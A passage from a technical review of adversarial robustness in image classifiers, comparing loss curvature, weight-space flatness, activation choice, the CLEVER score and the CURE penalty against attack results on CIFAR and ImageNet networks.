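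These studies show that robustness on training images poorly predicts robustness on new ones. They don't show how much of the drop in robustness comes from curvature, because Rice and colleagues measured error rates and Stutz and colleagues studied the loss surface over the weights.

### Flatness over the weights

Flatness over the weights might matter for generalisation because training and test images give slightly different loss surfaces. Training finds weights where the loss on training images is low. If the test surface has a similar shape but a slightly shifted minimum, those weights are slightly off that minimum. This barely raises the test loss in a flat valley, but can raise it much more in a narrow one. For robustness, the relevant surface is the adversarial loss as a function of the weights, which involves changing the weights and the images together.

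Wu and colleagues plotted this surface along random directions. They generated new adversarial examples for every setting of the weights, because examples made for the original weights are weaker against altered weights and make the surface look too flat. During ordinary adversarial training, the surface stayed flat until about the 103rd pass, when the network was most robust on test images. It then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

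They turned this observation into a training method called adversarial weight perturbation. It attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

For each batch, the program makes an adversarial change $\delta_i$ to each image, then finds a single change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on the whole batch. The change in each layer $l$ can be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5% or 1%. The program computes the usual training update at the altered weights and then removes $v$. Using $v$ adds about 8% to the training time.

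On CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. On CIFAR-100, it raised it from 20.8% to 30.3%, only 0.4 points below the best pass. Some overfitting remained on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell from 59.1% at the best pass to 55.9% at the end. The best pass also improved, which suggests that the method does more than replace early stopping. Under AutoAttack, a larger CIFAR-10 network gained 1.4 points with plain adversarial training and 3.1 points with TRADES. Wu and colleagues chose the best pass separately for each attack using the test images, so the best-pass figures are slightly optimistic.

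Wu and colleagues' results also show that a flat loss surface isn't enough for high robust accuracy on unseen images. Among the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% on the training images. Raising $\gamma$, the limit on adversarial weight changes relative to each layer's size, to 2% made the surface even flatter but lowered robust accuracy on both sets. Random weight changes of up to 100% of each layer's size flattened the surface about as much as adversarial changes of 0.5%, but produced a less robust network. They judged flatness in each case from plots.

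Stutz and colleagues put numbers on it. For the average case, they measured how much random weight changes $\nu$ raise the adversarial loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

They averaged this over 1,000 test images and ten random weight changes, each up to half the size of a layer's weights. For their worst-case version, they searched for the most harmful weight change up to 0.075% of the size of a layer's weights. Both limits grow with the weights, as does the relative sharpness that Walter and colleagues compute at the penultimate layer. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's outputs therefore does not change the results.

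The top eigenvalue of the Hessian over weights depends on the scale of the weights. For the plain adversarially trained network, it was 1,990, but it fell to 505 when Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of the weights and rose to 7,936 when they halved it. Neither change affected robustness. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness across networks.

Across all the trained networks, average-case flatness correlated with adversarial loss on test images, with a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87. For worst-case flatness, the Pearson correlation was 0.54. Flatness measured on training images also predicted adversarial loss on test images, so it can be used to detect poor robustness without held-out data.

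The link to robust accuracy is weaker. The 19 training methods in the paper's main table give a correlation with robust error of about 0.66 for average-case flatness and about 0.69 for worst-case flatness, so the apparent advantage of the average case disappears in this smaller set. Confidence may explain part of the stronger link to robust loss. Multiplying all the logits by 2 changes no label, but it tends to raise the loss on misclassified images and to magnify any change in the loss. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less confident, fits this explanation. It improved average-case flatness from 1.21 to 0.65 (lower is flatter) but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

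As in the earlier plots, the flattest network wasn't the most robust. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, had the best average-case flatness, 0.28, and a robust accuracy of 41.4%. Training with extra unlabelled images gave a slightly worse flatness, 0.32, but a higher robust accuracy, 51.1%. Adversarial weight perturbation improved worst-case flatness from 6.48 to 2.68, but AutoAugment reached 0.69 without perturbing any weights during training. Sharp networks in this set were rarely among the most robust, so a very sharp surface is a reason to suspect low robustness, but a flat surface doesn't establish that robustness is high.

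### Activation functions and the two Hessians

Researchers have also tried to reduce robust overfitting by choosing less curved activation functions. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from the input Hessian of a network with two layers. If $W$ holds the first layer's weights, $w_2$ the second layer's, and $\sigma$ is the activation, the Hessian of the output is

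$$W^{\top}\operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma''(Wx)\odot w_2\big)W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every term contains the activation's second derivative, so a more sharply bending activation can make the output more curved around the image.

They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their activation. GELU, Mish and SiLU are smooth functions shaped roughly like ReLU. LiSHT, which is $x\tanh x$, bends more sharply than any of them. The table shows the networks' robust accuracies on CIFAR-10. For early stopping, they chose the stopping point using held-out images.

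| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images, end | Test images, end | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | Undefined at the kink | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | About 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The accuracy gap between training and test images falls from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because accuracy on training images is lower. The accuracy lost by training too long also falls, from 3.1 points to 0.5. Test accuracy hardly changes, and with early stopping ReLU does slightly better than SiLU.

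SiLU was more useful on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, its robust accuracy on test images was 24.3%, compared with 18.8% for ReLU. ReLU reached 25.9% with early stopping, so SiLU's practical benefit is that training can run to the end without losing much robustness.

Singla and colleagues measured the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian on a batch of test images and found larger values for the more curved activations. This supports a link between activation curvature and input curvature. The link between input curvature and robustness looks weak, because LiSHT and SiLU differed in input curvature but were within a point of each other in robustness with early stopping.

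The result also depends on the training set-up, so low activation curvature doesn't reliably prevent robust overfitting. When Stutz and colleagues used SiLU, their network overfitted severely, ending with a robust accuracy of 94.4% on training images and 40.0% on test images. They trained for 150 passes instead of 200 and used different learning rates, among other changes.

Yu and colleagues found that a largest second derivative of 4 to 10 worked best, while Singla and colleagues favored low curvature. Their results fit the same pattern, but their conclusions differ because 
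Yu and colleagues focused on test accuracy and Singla and colleagues on the gap between training and test accuracy. Both groups tested $x$ multiplied by the sigmoid of $\beta x$, whose largest second derivative is $\beta/2$. As Singla and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, and the largest second derivative from 0.25 to 5, final robust accuracy rose from 45.2% to 50.6% on test images and from 47.0% to 89.2% on training images. The gap widened from 1.8 to 38.6 points even though the network became more robust on new images.

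Yu and colleagues tested two architectures, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training, and the best range for the activation function's largest second derivative was about the same in each case. With a largest second derivative of 7, their activations reached 54.5% to 54.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.7% for GELU and 51.4% for ReLU. But the largest second derivative doesn't determine robust accuracy by itself. In their table, ELU, another smooth activation, has a largest second derivative of 1.0 and a robust accuracy of 43.1%, while SiLU has 0.5 and 48.1%.

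They attribute the result to the Hessian over weights, whose diagonal entries were smallest in the same range. However, they measured these entries on networks trained without attacks, while the robust accuracies come from adversarially trained networks. Rescaling the weights also changes the diagonal entries, as it did the top eigenvalue for Stutz and colleagues. The proposed mechanism therefore has only indirect support, although results across several settings directly support the link between activation and accuracy.

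### Measuring on held-out images

Researchers who use curvature to describe how a network behaves on new inputs should measure it on images that played no part in training. Before training, they can set aside some training images for choosing the stopping point and other settings, as Rice and colleagues recommend, and keep the test images for the final measurement. If they also use curvature to decide when to stop, they should compute it on the images they set aside.

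The same measurement on a random sample of training images is still worth reporting. It should use the same network, attack, step size $h$ and number of images. A large difference in raw curvature between the two sets may come mainly from confidence, so researchers should also report slope, normalised curvature and robust accuracy for both. Because robust overfitting can begin halfway through training, they should also state at which pass they took the measurements.

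A network can narrow the gap between its training and test figures by doing worse on its training images, so readers need both figures to tell whether a smaller gap came from better results on new images.

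## Checking average curvature against attacks

If average curvature measures robustness, it should rank networks in roughly the same order as strong attacks do. Researchers have rarely tested this on many independently trained networks, and a weak attack can make the test misleading. Walter and colleagues rescaled one layer of a trained network, which made its loss look flat and its accuracy under the PGD attack look excellent, although the network was as easy to fool as before.

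### How to run the comparison

The comparison needs curvature values and attack results for the same images.

1. Collect networks trained in different ways, with several from each training method, and fix the list before measuring anything.
2. Draw a random sample of test images and use it for every network. At each image, record the curvature, the slope, the logit margin and the network's confidence.
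3. Attack the same images with AutoAttack. Three of its four attacks follow gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's outputs.
4. Run a longer gradient-free attack separately, and try adversarial examples made for other networks. Count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.
5. Rank the networks from lowest to highest average curvature and from highest to lowest robust accuracy. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

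Images that a network misclassifies without any attack also lower its robust accuracy, so it's worth repeating the comparison using only the images that every network classifies correctly.

Four networks are too few to settle whether curvature or slope better predicts robustness. Srinivas and colleagues reported slope, normalised curvature and accuracy under PGD attack for four CIFAR-100 networks. At an attack budget of 0.1, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.8 with low curvature and 0.6 with low slope, so curvature seems the better predictor. But the Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks, is higher for low slope (0.97) than for low curvature (0.67). One in six random orderings of four networks would also reach a rank correlation of at least 0.8.

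Testing more networks gives a more precise estimate of the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89 with 10 networks and 0.46 to 0.71 with 100.

Mixing ordinary and adversarially trained networks can be enough to produce a high correlation between curvature and robust accuracy. Suppose two equally large groups differ by four within-group standard deviations in both quantities, but the quantities are unrelated within each group. The overall correlation has a magnitude of 0.8, only because adversarial training changes both quantities. Researchers should therefore also compute the correlation within each training method.

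### What published comparisons found

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, compared input curvature with vulnerability along a path between two networks. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, the path is

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

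Training $\theta$ gave the networks along the path a low loss on clean images. The loss on attacked images still rose to a barrier between the two ends, and this loss correlated highly with the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

This supports a link, but neighbouring networks on the path have almost the same weights, so they don't count as independent evidence. Two quantities that change smoothly along one curve can easily correlate. The loss on attacked images also depends on confidence, so it isn't interchangeable with robust accuracy.

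Curvature measures may also rank two robust networks differently. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares a non-robust ImageNet classifier with two robust ones, only one of them adversarially trained. Over 3,200 validation images, the two robust networks had almost identical distributions of normalised curvature, with a slightly higher average for the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained network had the lower local linearity error over 10,000 images.

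The loss at points between each clean image and its attacked version suggests a reason. The adversarially trained network had a higher loss than the other network very close to the clean image, but a lower loss farther away. The Hessian at the clean image can miss this reversal, whereas the local linearity error covers the whole budget.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, studied far more networks, but they compared weight-space sharpness with the slope of the network's output. The link comes from the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by weights $W$. If $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $Wx$, the derivative with respect to $x$ is $JW$, and the derivative with respect to $W$ has size $\|J\|_F\|x\|$. Therefore

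$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F.$$

For a network that fits its training data almost perfectly under a squared loss, sharpness is the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to all the weights. Low sharpness therefore limits the average slope at the training inputs, provided $\|W\|/\|x\|$ isn't large.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. Sharpness and average slope correlated well in all the experiments. However, when they multiplied sharpness by the weight and input factors in their bound, the result sometimes correlated negatively with slope. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, sharpness and slope did not correlate until both were normalised for scale. They then generally rose together, although MobileViT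 and two FastViT models were outliers.

None of these three studies reports a correlation between input curvature and robust accuracy across many independently trained networks. The correlation of about 0.66 that Stutz and colleagues found across 19 training methods is for flatness over the weights. Average input curvature is therefore much less validated as a way to rank networks than its wide use might suggest.

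### Relative sharpness and its bound

Walter and colleagues measured flatness over the weights $w$ that turn a network's features $\phi$ into class scores. They call this the penultimate layer, because a softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Their measure, relative sharpness, is the squared size of these weights times the trace of the loss Hessian over them. For one image and the cross-entropy loss, it equals

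$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The three factors are weight size, lack of confidence and feature size.

The middle factor is the trace of $\operatorname{diag}(\hat y) - \hat y\hat y^{\top}$, the cross-entropy matrix that also appears in the input Hessian. Each class score is a sum of weights times features, so differentiating with respect to the weights introduces a matrix of feature products, whose trace is $\sum_i\phi_i^2$.

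With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.18 at 90% confidence and 0.002 at 99.9%. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so with the same weights and feature size, a prediction made with 99.9% confidence is equally flat whether it's right or wrong.

To connect $\kappa$ to attacks, Walter and colleagues assume that the features change by at most $L$ times as much as the image and that the feature vector has a length of at least $r$. A change of length $\delta$ to the image then changes the features by at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of their length. Because the layer is linear, a suitable change to its weights of the same relative size has the same effect. Expanding the loss in the weights gives their bound for $k$ classes and $m$ features:

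$$\ell(x+r') - \ell(x) \le \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2 + \frac{kmL^6}{24r^3}\,\delta^3, \qquad \|r'\|\le\delta.$$

The bound assumes inputs of length at most 1 and a network at a minimum of its loss. It omits the slope term, and Opazo objected to that omission.

Even without that objection, flatness guarantees little robustness. Suppose the loss may rise by at most $\tau$. If the first term dominates, the guaranteed distance is $(r/L)\sqrt{2\tau/\kappa}$, so cutting the sharpness $\kappa$ to a quarter doubles the distance. (The paper gives a cube-root relationship instead, but its appendix divides the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient.) If $\kappa$ is zero, the second term still limits the distance to $(r/L^2)(24\tau/km)^{1/3}$. With 10 classes, 512 features, $r=1$, $L=10$ and $\tau=1$, this is only 0.0017. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical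 guarantee.

### Changing flatness without retraining

To vary sharpness in a trained network, Walter and colleagues multiplied the penultimate-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, which rescales the class scores without changing the predicted labels. They describe larger factors as flattening the network. This is true for confident predictions, but for less confident ones the growth in $\|w\|^2$ can outweigh the gain in confidence. In a two-class example where the correct class initially scores 4 higher than the other, relative sharpness is 0.7 times its original value at a factor of 0.25, 1.5 times at 0.5 and 0.016 times at 2.5.

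A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly after an attack of 25 small PGD steps, up to a Euclidean distance of 0.025. The paper also reports the loss of the rescaled networks along the same attack paths. In its example, the loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant and then rose abruptly.

Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch before this rise a basin. Basin width varied considerably between images, and images with lower relative sharpness in the original network tended to have wider basins. Three other architectures showed the same pattern, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. So within one network, sharpness at an image partly predicts how far the loss stays flat.

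The trace of the Hessian is not a good basis for comparing networks. When Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the basins were about 20 times wider, but the trace was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. The more robust network was therefore slightly sharper by this measure, which they attribute to its lower confidence.

Walter and colleagues also tracked relative sharpness during a stronger attack, ten PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Sharpness peaked at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attacked images ended up in broad, flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence. The researchers call these regions the "Uncanny Valley". They saw the same rise and fall in sharpness in four earlier layers of a WideResNet.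 In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy, but an attacker who knew the threshold could search for image changes that evade it.

### What rescaling implies for any ranking

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues raised the scaling factor from 1 to 100, and ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD went from 0% to 93%, the same as its accuracy on clean images. Relative sharpness correlated strongly with this apparent robustness. But adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the rescaled networks every time.

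Numerical rounding can produce this effect. If the correct class's logit leads by 10, multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead to 1,000, and a computer stores $e^{-1000}$ as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A researcher who compared flatness only with accuracy under this attack would find a strong correlation caused entirely by gradient masking. Testing with adversarial examples made for the original network reveals the problem, and AutoAttack includes an attack whose loss doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.

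Rescaling can also reverse a ranking by curvature. Suppose two ReLU networks classify all the test images correctly. Multiplying the logits of the more curved network by a large enough number brings the curvature of its loss close to zero at every test image that is not on a kink. It then ranks as the flatter network, although its labels and adversarial distances have not changed. Walter and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of sharpness scores over the weights. For correctly classified images, the Hessian shrinks exponentially as the logits grow, which outweighs any polynomial growth from the larger weights.

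A ranking by average loss curvature therefore means little unless the networks' logits have comparable scales. Dividing by the slope of the loss doesn't solve this, since larger logits can raise normalised curvature, as they did in the linear example. One solution is to divide the curvature of the logit margin by its slope. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. Another is to choose each network's logit scale to minimise its loss on held-out images, which makes the networks' confidence more comparable. Neither makes curvature a complete measure of robustness, because an image's distance from the boundary also depends on the size of the margin.

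### The dispute over CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the CLEVER score to measure robustness without running an attack. Let $g$ be the logit of the predicted class minus that of a rival class, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ within a distance $R$ of the image. Then no change shorter than

$$\min\big(g(x)/L,\; R\big)$$

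can make the rival class win. CLEVER estimates $L$ by computing gradients at batches of random points and taking the largest norm in each batch. It then fits these maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper end point, and uses the end point as $L$.

Weng and colleagues reported that the scores agreed with the distances found by powerful attacks on ImageNet networks. Networks with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's predicted probabilities, also got better scores.

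Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimated bound may not be a true bound. His counterexample adds a rounding step, $h(x) = \lceil cx\rceil/c$, in front of an undefended network. With $c = 255$, the image barely changes and the network is still easy to fool, but its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and rates the network as highly robust.

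CLEVER's formula requires a limit on the slope, which a staircase with vertical jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which random samples can still miss if the ramps are narrow enough. He added that sigmoid units inside a network can saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero. The user then gets a good score with no warning that it may be wrong.

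In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they compute gradients from the logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax. They added that sampling many random points helps to escape small masked regions. For steps such as rounding, they used an approximation called BPDA, which applies the step to the image but computes the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images by reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3 or by applying JPEG compression. Average CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28%, so neither step made the network appear more robust.

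The reply deals with the staircase for users who know that the network contains one, and Goodfellow had already allowed that such users might be able to correct for it. His objection about silent failures still stands, because working with logits doesn't prevent saturation in earlier layers. The reply also lists defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking that attacks can bypass, whereas the original paper had presented distillation's better scores as a success. Larger logits alone can't explain those scores, because they increase the margin and the slope equally.

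The same reply extended CLEVER to curvature. The second-order score uses the earlier certificate formula for $\rho$, but takes the margin, slope and curvature from $g$ instead of the loss, and estimates the cap $M$ from random points within the distance $R$. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this score either. Weng and colleagues tried both versions on a seven-layer CIFAR network with smooth activations. For randomly chosen rival classes, the average score was 0.049 without curvature and 0.036 with it, while an attack needed an average distance of 0.264, about five to seven times as large. Using curvature didn't consistently improve the score. It raised the score for 82% of images when the rival was the second most likely class, but for only 24% when the rival was random. Since both scores estimate a lower bound, a higher value is more informative only if it stays below the true distance.

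CLEVER can still be useful for estimating the local Lipschitz constant, but it can't replace the attacks in the comparison because gradient masking can distort both CLEVER and average curvature.

### The curvature of representation paths

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, also link low curvature to adversarial training, but they measure a different curvature. They show a network the frames of a video and record its internal representation $x_t$ of each frame. The step between two frames is $v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps,

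$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right),$$

averaged over the video. If the representation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0), the angle is zero. If it turns to (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90 degrees. Earlier research had found that human vision straightens natural videos in this sense.

All the adversarially trained image classifiers produced straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most made the paths straighter than they were in the original pixels. Networks trained to cope with corruptions such as noise and blur didn't straighten the paths this way, and neither did networks designed to tolerate small image shifts. Adversarially trained networks for segmentation, which labels every pixel, made the paths more curved than they were in the original pixels.

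Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbation budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, those with straighter paths were more accurate under attack. Harrington and colleagues used a single gradient-based attack from AutoAttack. The differences in training budget could have affected straightness and accuracy separately.

VOneNet, a network whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, is an exception. Others had reported that it resists attacks better than a standard network, but the paths were far more curved in its later layers than in pixel space. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, rather than robustness alone, produces straight paths.

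Path curvature is computed without a loss, a label or a second derivative with respect to the image. A linear network's logits have a zero input Hessian, but a video that curves in pixel space can still curve in the network's representation. Conversely, a network could straighten natural videos while its loss curves sharply in directions those videos never take. Results about one kind of curvature therefore can't validate the other.

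### Signs that a low average is false comfort

People who suspect gradient masking usually have to design a stronger attack, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* describes as often non-obvious and time-consuming. Some simpler checks can show that a low average curvature is unreliable:

- Square Attack, or adversarial examples made for another network, succeed on many images where PGD fails.
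- Accuracy stays above guessing at a very large budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack should leave no more than chance accuracy.
- Many input gradients are exactly zero, or the network is much more confident than the others in the comparison.
- Doubling one network's logits changes its place in the ranking.
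- Curvature is low at the clean images but much higher partway along the path of a successful attack.
- A CLEVER score is larger than the distance at which an attack has already fooled the network on that image. The score is then certainly wrong as a lower bound.
- Curvature separates adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but has no correlation with robust accuracy within either group.

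## Training for low curvature to test whether it causes robustness

Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, so the fall in curvature that comes with it could be a side effect. A stronger test is to train for low curvature directly, without training the network to classify attacked images. If robust accuracy then rises and nothing else relevant has changed, lower curvature contributes to robustness. In the best-known experiment of this kind, robust accuracy rose from zero to more than a third. Later measurements suggest that much of the gain came from a lower slope, which the same training also produces.

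### The CURE penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their method curvature regularisation, or CURE. They wanted to penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian, but estimating it at every training image would take many random vectors, and most of these would point in directions with almost no curvature. They therefore penalised the gradient's change along its own sign direction, where curvature tends to be high. The penalty at an image is

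$$L_r = \big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|}.$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $L_r$ times a constant that absorbs the factor $1/h^2$. Fine-tuning started from networks that had already had ordinary training and lasted 20 passes through the data. The step $h$ grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes and then stayed at 1.5.

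CURE differs from adversarial training because it uses the second point, $x+hz$, only to compare gradients and does not train the network to label altered images correctly. On the pixel scale that the paper states, this point also differs from the image by about a 300th of the attack budget.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
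|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | Clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet | Attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the fall in curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. They suggest that CURE falls short of adversarial training because adversarial training also has higher-order effects, or because they didn't find the best penalty weight and step size.

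The CURE network's curvature profile was very similar to that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. If the profile determined robustness, we would expect the two networks to have similar robust accuracy. This can't be checked from the paper, because the adversarial training results in the table come from a different training procedure.

### Stronger attacks on CURE

A network trained to keep its gradients stable might withstand PGD only because its gradients are misleading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on the WideResNet. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Under SPSA, which estimates its attack direction from loss values alone, robust accuracy was 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have found more failures than PGD, but it found fewer. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reduced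 the logit margin by similar amounts, though SPSA reduced it more on a few images.

Croce and Hein (2020) ran a harder test, AutoAttack, on 49 networks from published defences in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced it. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of the networks, and more than 30 points below for eight. CURE's robust accuracy fell much less, from 36.3% to 33.7% on ResNet-18 and from 41.4% to 38.5% on the WideResNet. The drop was about the same for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

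Qin and colleagues ran targeted attacks towards each wrong class on a published CURE network, and counted an image as robust only if all the attacks failed. Robust accuracy was 37.6%. Their own version, trained with softplus activations and a different learning-rate schedule, reached 45.4%. The same changes raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 44.5% to 48.8%. They attribute the improvement largely to the schedule, so part of CURE's original shortfall probably came from how its networks were trained.

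These results leave little doubt that CURE makes networks more robust. They don't show that it does so through curvature.

### How a curvature penalty lowers the slope

The CURE penalty can fall because the loss becomes less steep, even if the logits stay linear. For example, a two-class network with linear logits might give an image's correct class a probability of 0.9. If the logit difference has a slope of 10, the loss at the image has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 9, and the decision boundary is 0.22 away. Halving the slope of the logits while keeping the probability at the image the same lowers the penalty, because the loss then has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 2.25. It also doubles the adversarial distance to 0.44.

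Separating the two effects requires a method that lowers curvature and leaves the slope alone. Srinivas and colleagues came close to this by working on the layers of the network instead of on the loss at each image. In one dimension, if a network $f$ applies the layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$ in order, its normalised curvature satisfies

$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right| \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right| \prod_{j<i} |f_j'|.$$

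(The paper's version also includes $f_i'$ in the product. That can't be right, because it fails for a single layer whose slope is below 1.) A network therefore has low normalised curvature if its activations bend gently and its layers don't stretch their inputs much.

Srinivas and colleagues replaced ReLU with a shifted softplus, $\log\big((1+e^{\beta x})/2\big)/\beta$, which approaches the line $x/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. Training adjusted $\beta$ in each layer, and a penalty pushed it down. They also fixed the spectral norm of the convolutional and fully connected layers at 1, and penalised stretching by the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. None of these penalties involves an image or a second derivative, so one pass through the data took only about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for ordinary training and 500 for CURE.

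### Slope against curvature

Srinivas and colleagues trained seven versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over test images, and accuracy under PGD at two Euclidean budgets.

| Training | Slope | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
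| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Two of the methods cut normalised curvature from 271 to about 70 without much change in slope. At a budget of 0.1, they raised robust accuracy by only 2.2 and 0.5 points. The slope penalty raised it by 23.5 points, even though its network had a higher normalised curvature of 89.

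The raw Hessian norm does not explain robustness any better. The network with softplus and weight decay has a Hessian norm of 1,053 and the CURE network has one of 979, a 7% difference, but their robust accuracies differ by 23 percentage points. Their slopes are 18.1 and 8.9, respectively.

CURE behaves here like a slope penalty. Its network has the same average slope as the slope-penalty network, and their accuracies are within a point of each other at every budget tested, even though the CURE network has higher normalised curvature. This makes it plausible that CURE also worked by reducing slope in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, but doesn't prove it.

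Curvature seems to matter more once the slope is low. At a budget of 0.2, the low-curvature design added 1.6 points to ordinary training and 4.6 points to training with a slope penalty. Adversarial training still did best at every budget, although its normalised curvature was more than twice that of the combined method. Its slope was slightly lower, and it may also have produced larger margins, which the paper doesn't report.

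The experiment can't exactly separate the effects of slope and curvature. The slope penalty halved the slope but also cut normalised curvature by two thirds, so some of its 23.5-point gain could be due to lower curvature. The small gains from the two methods that lowered only curvature suggest that this share is modest, unless lowering curvature helps mainly when the slope is already low.

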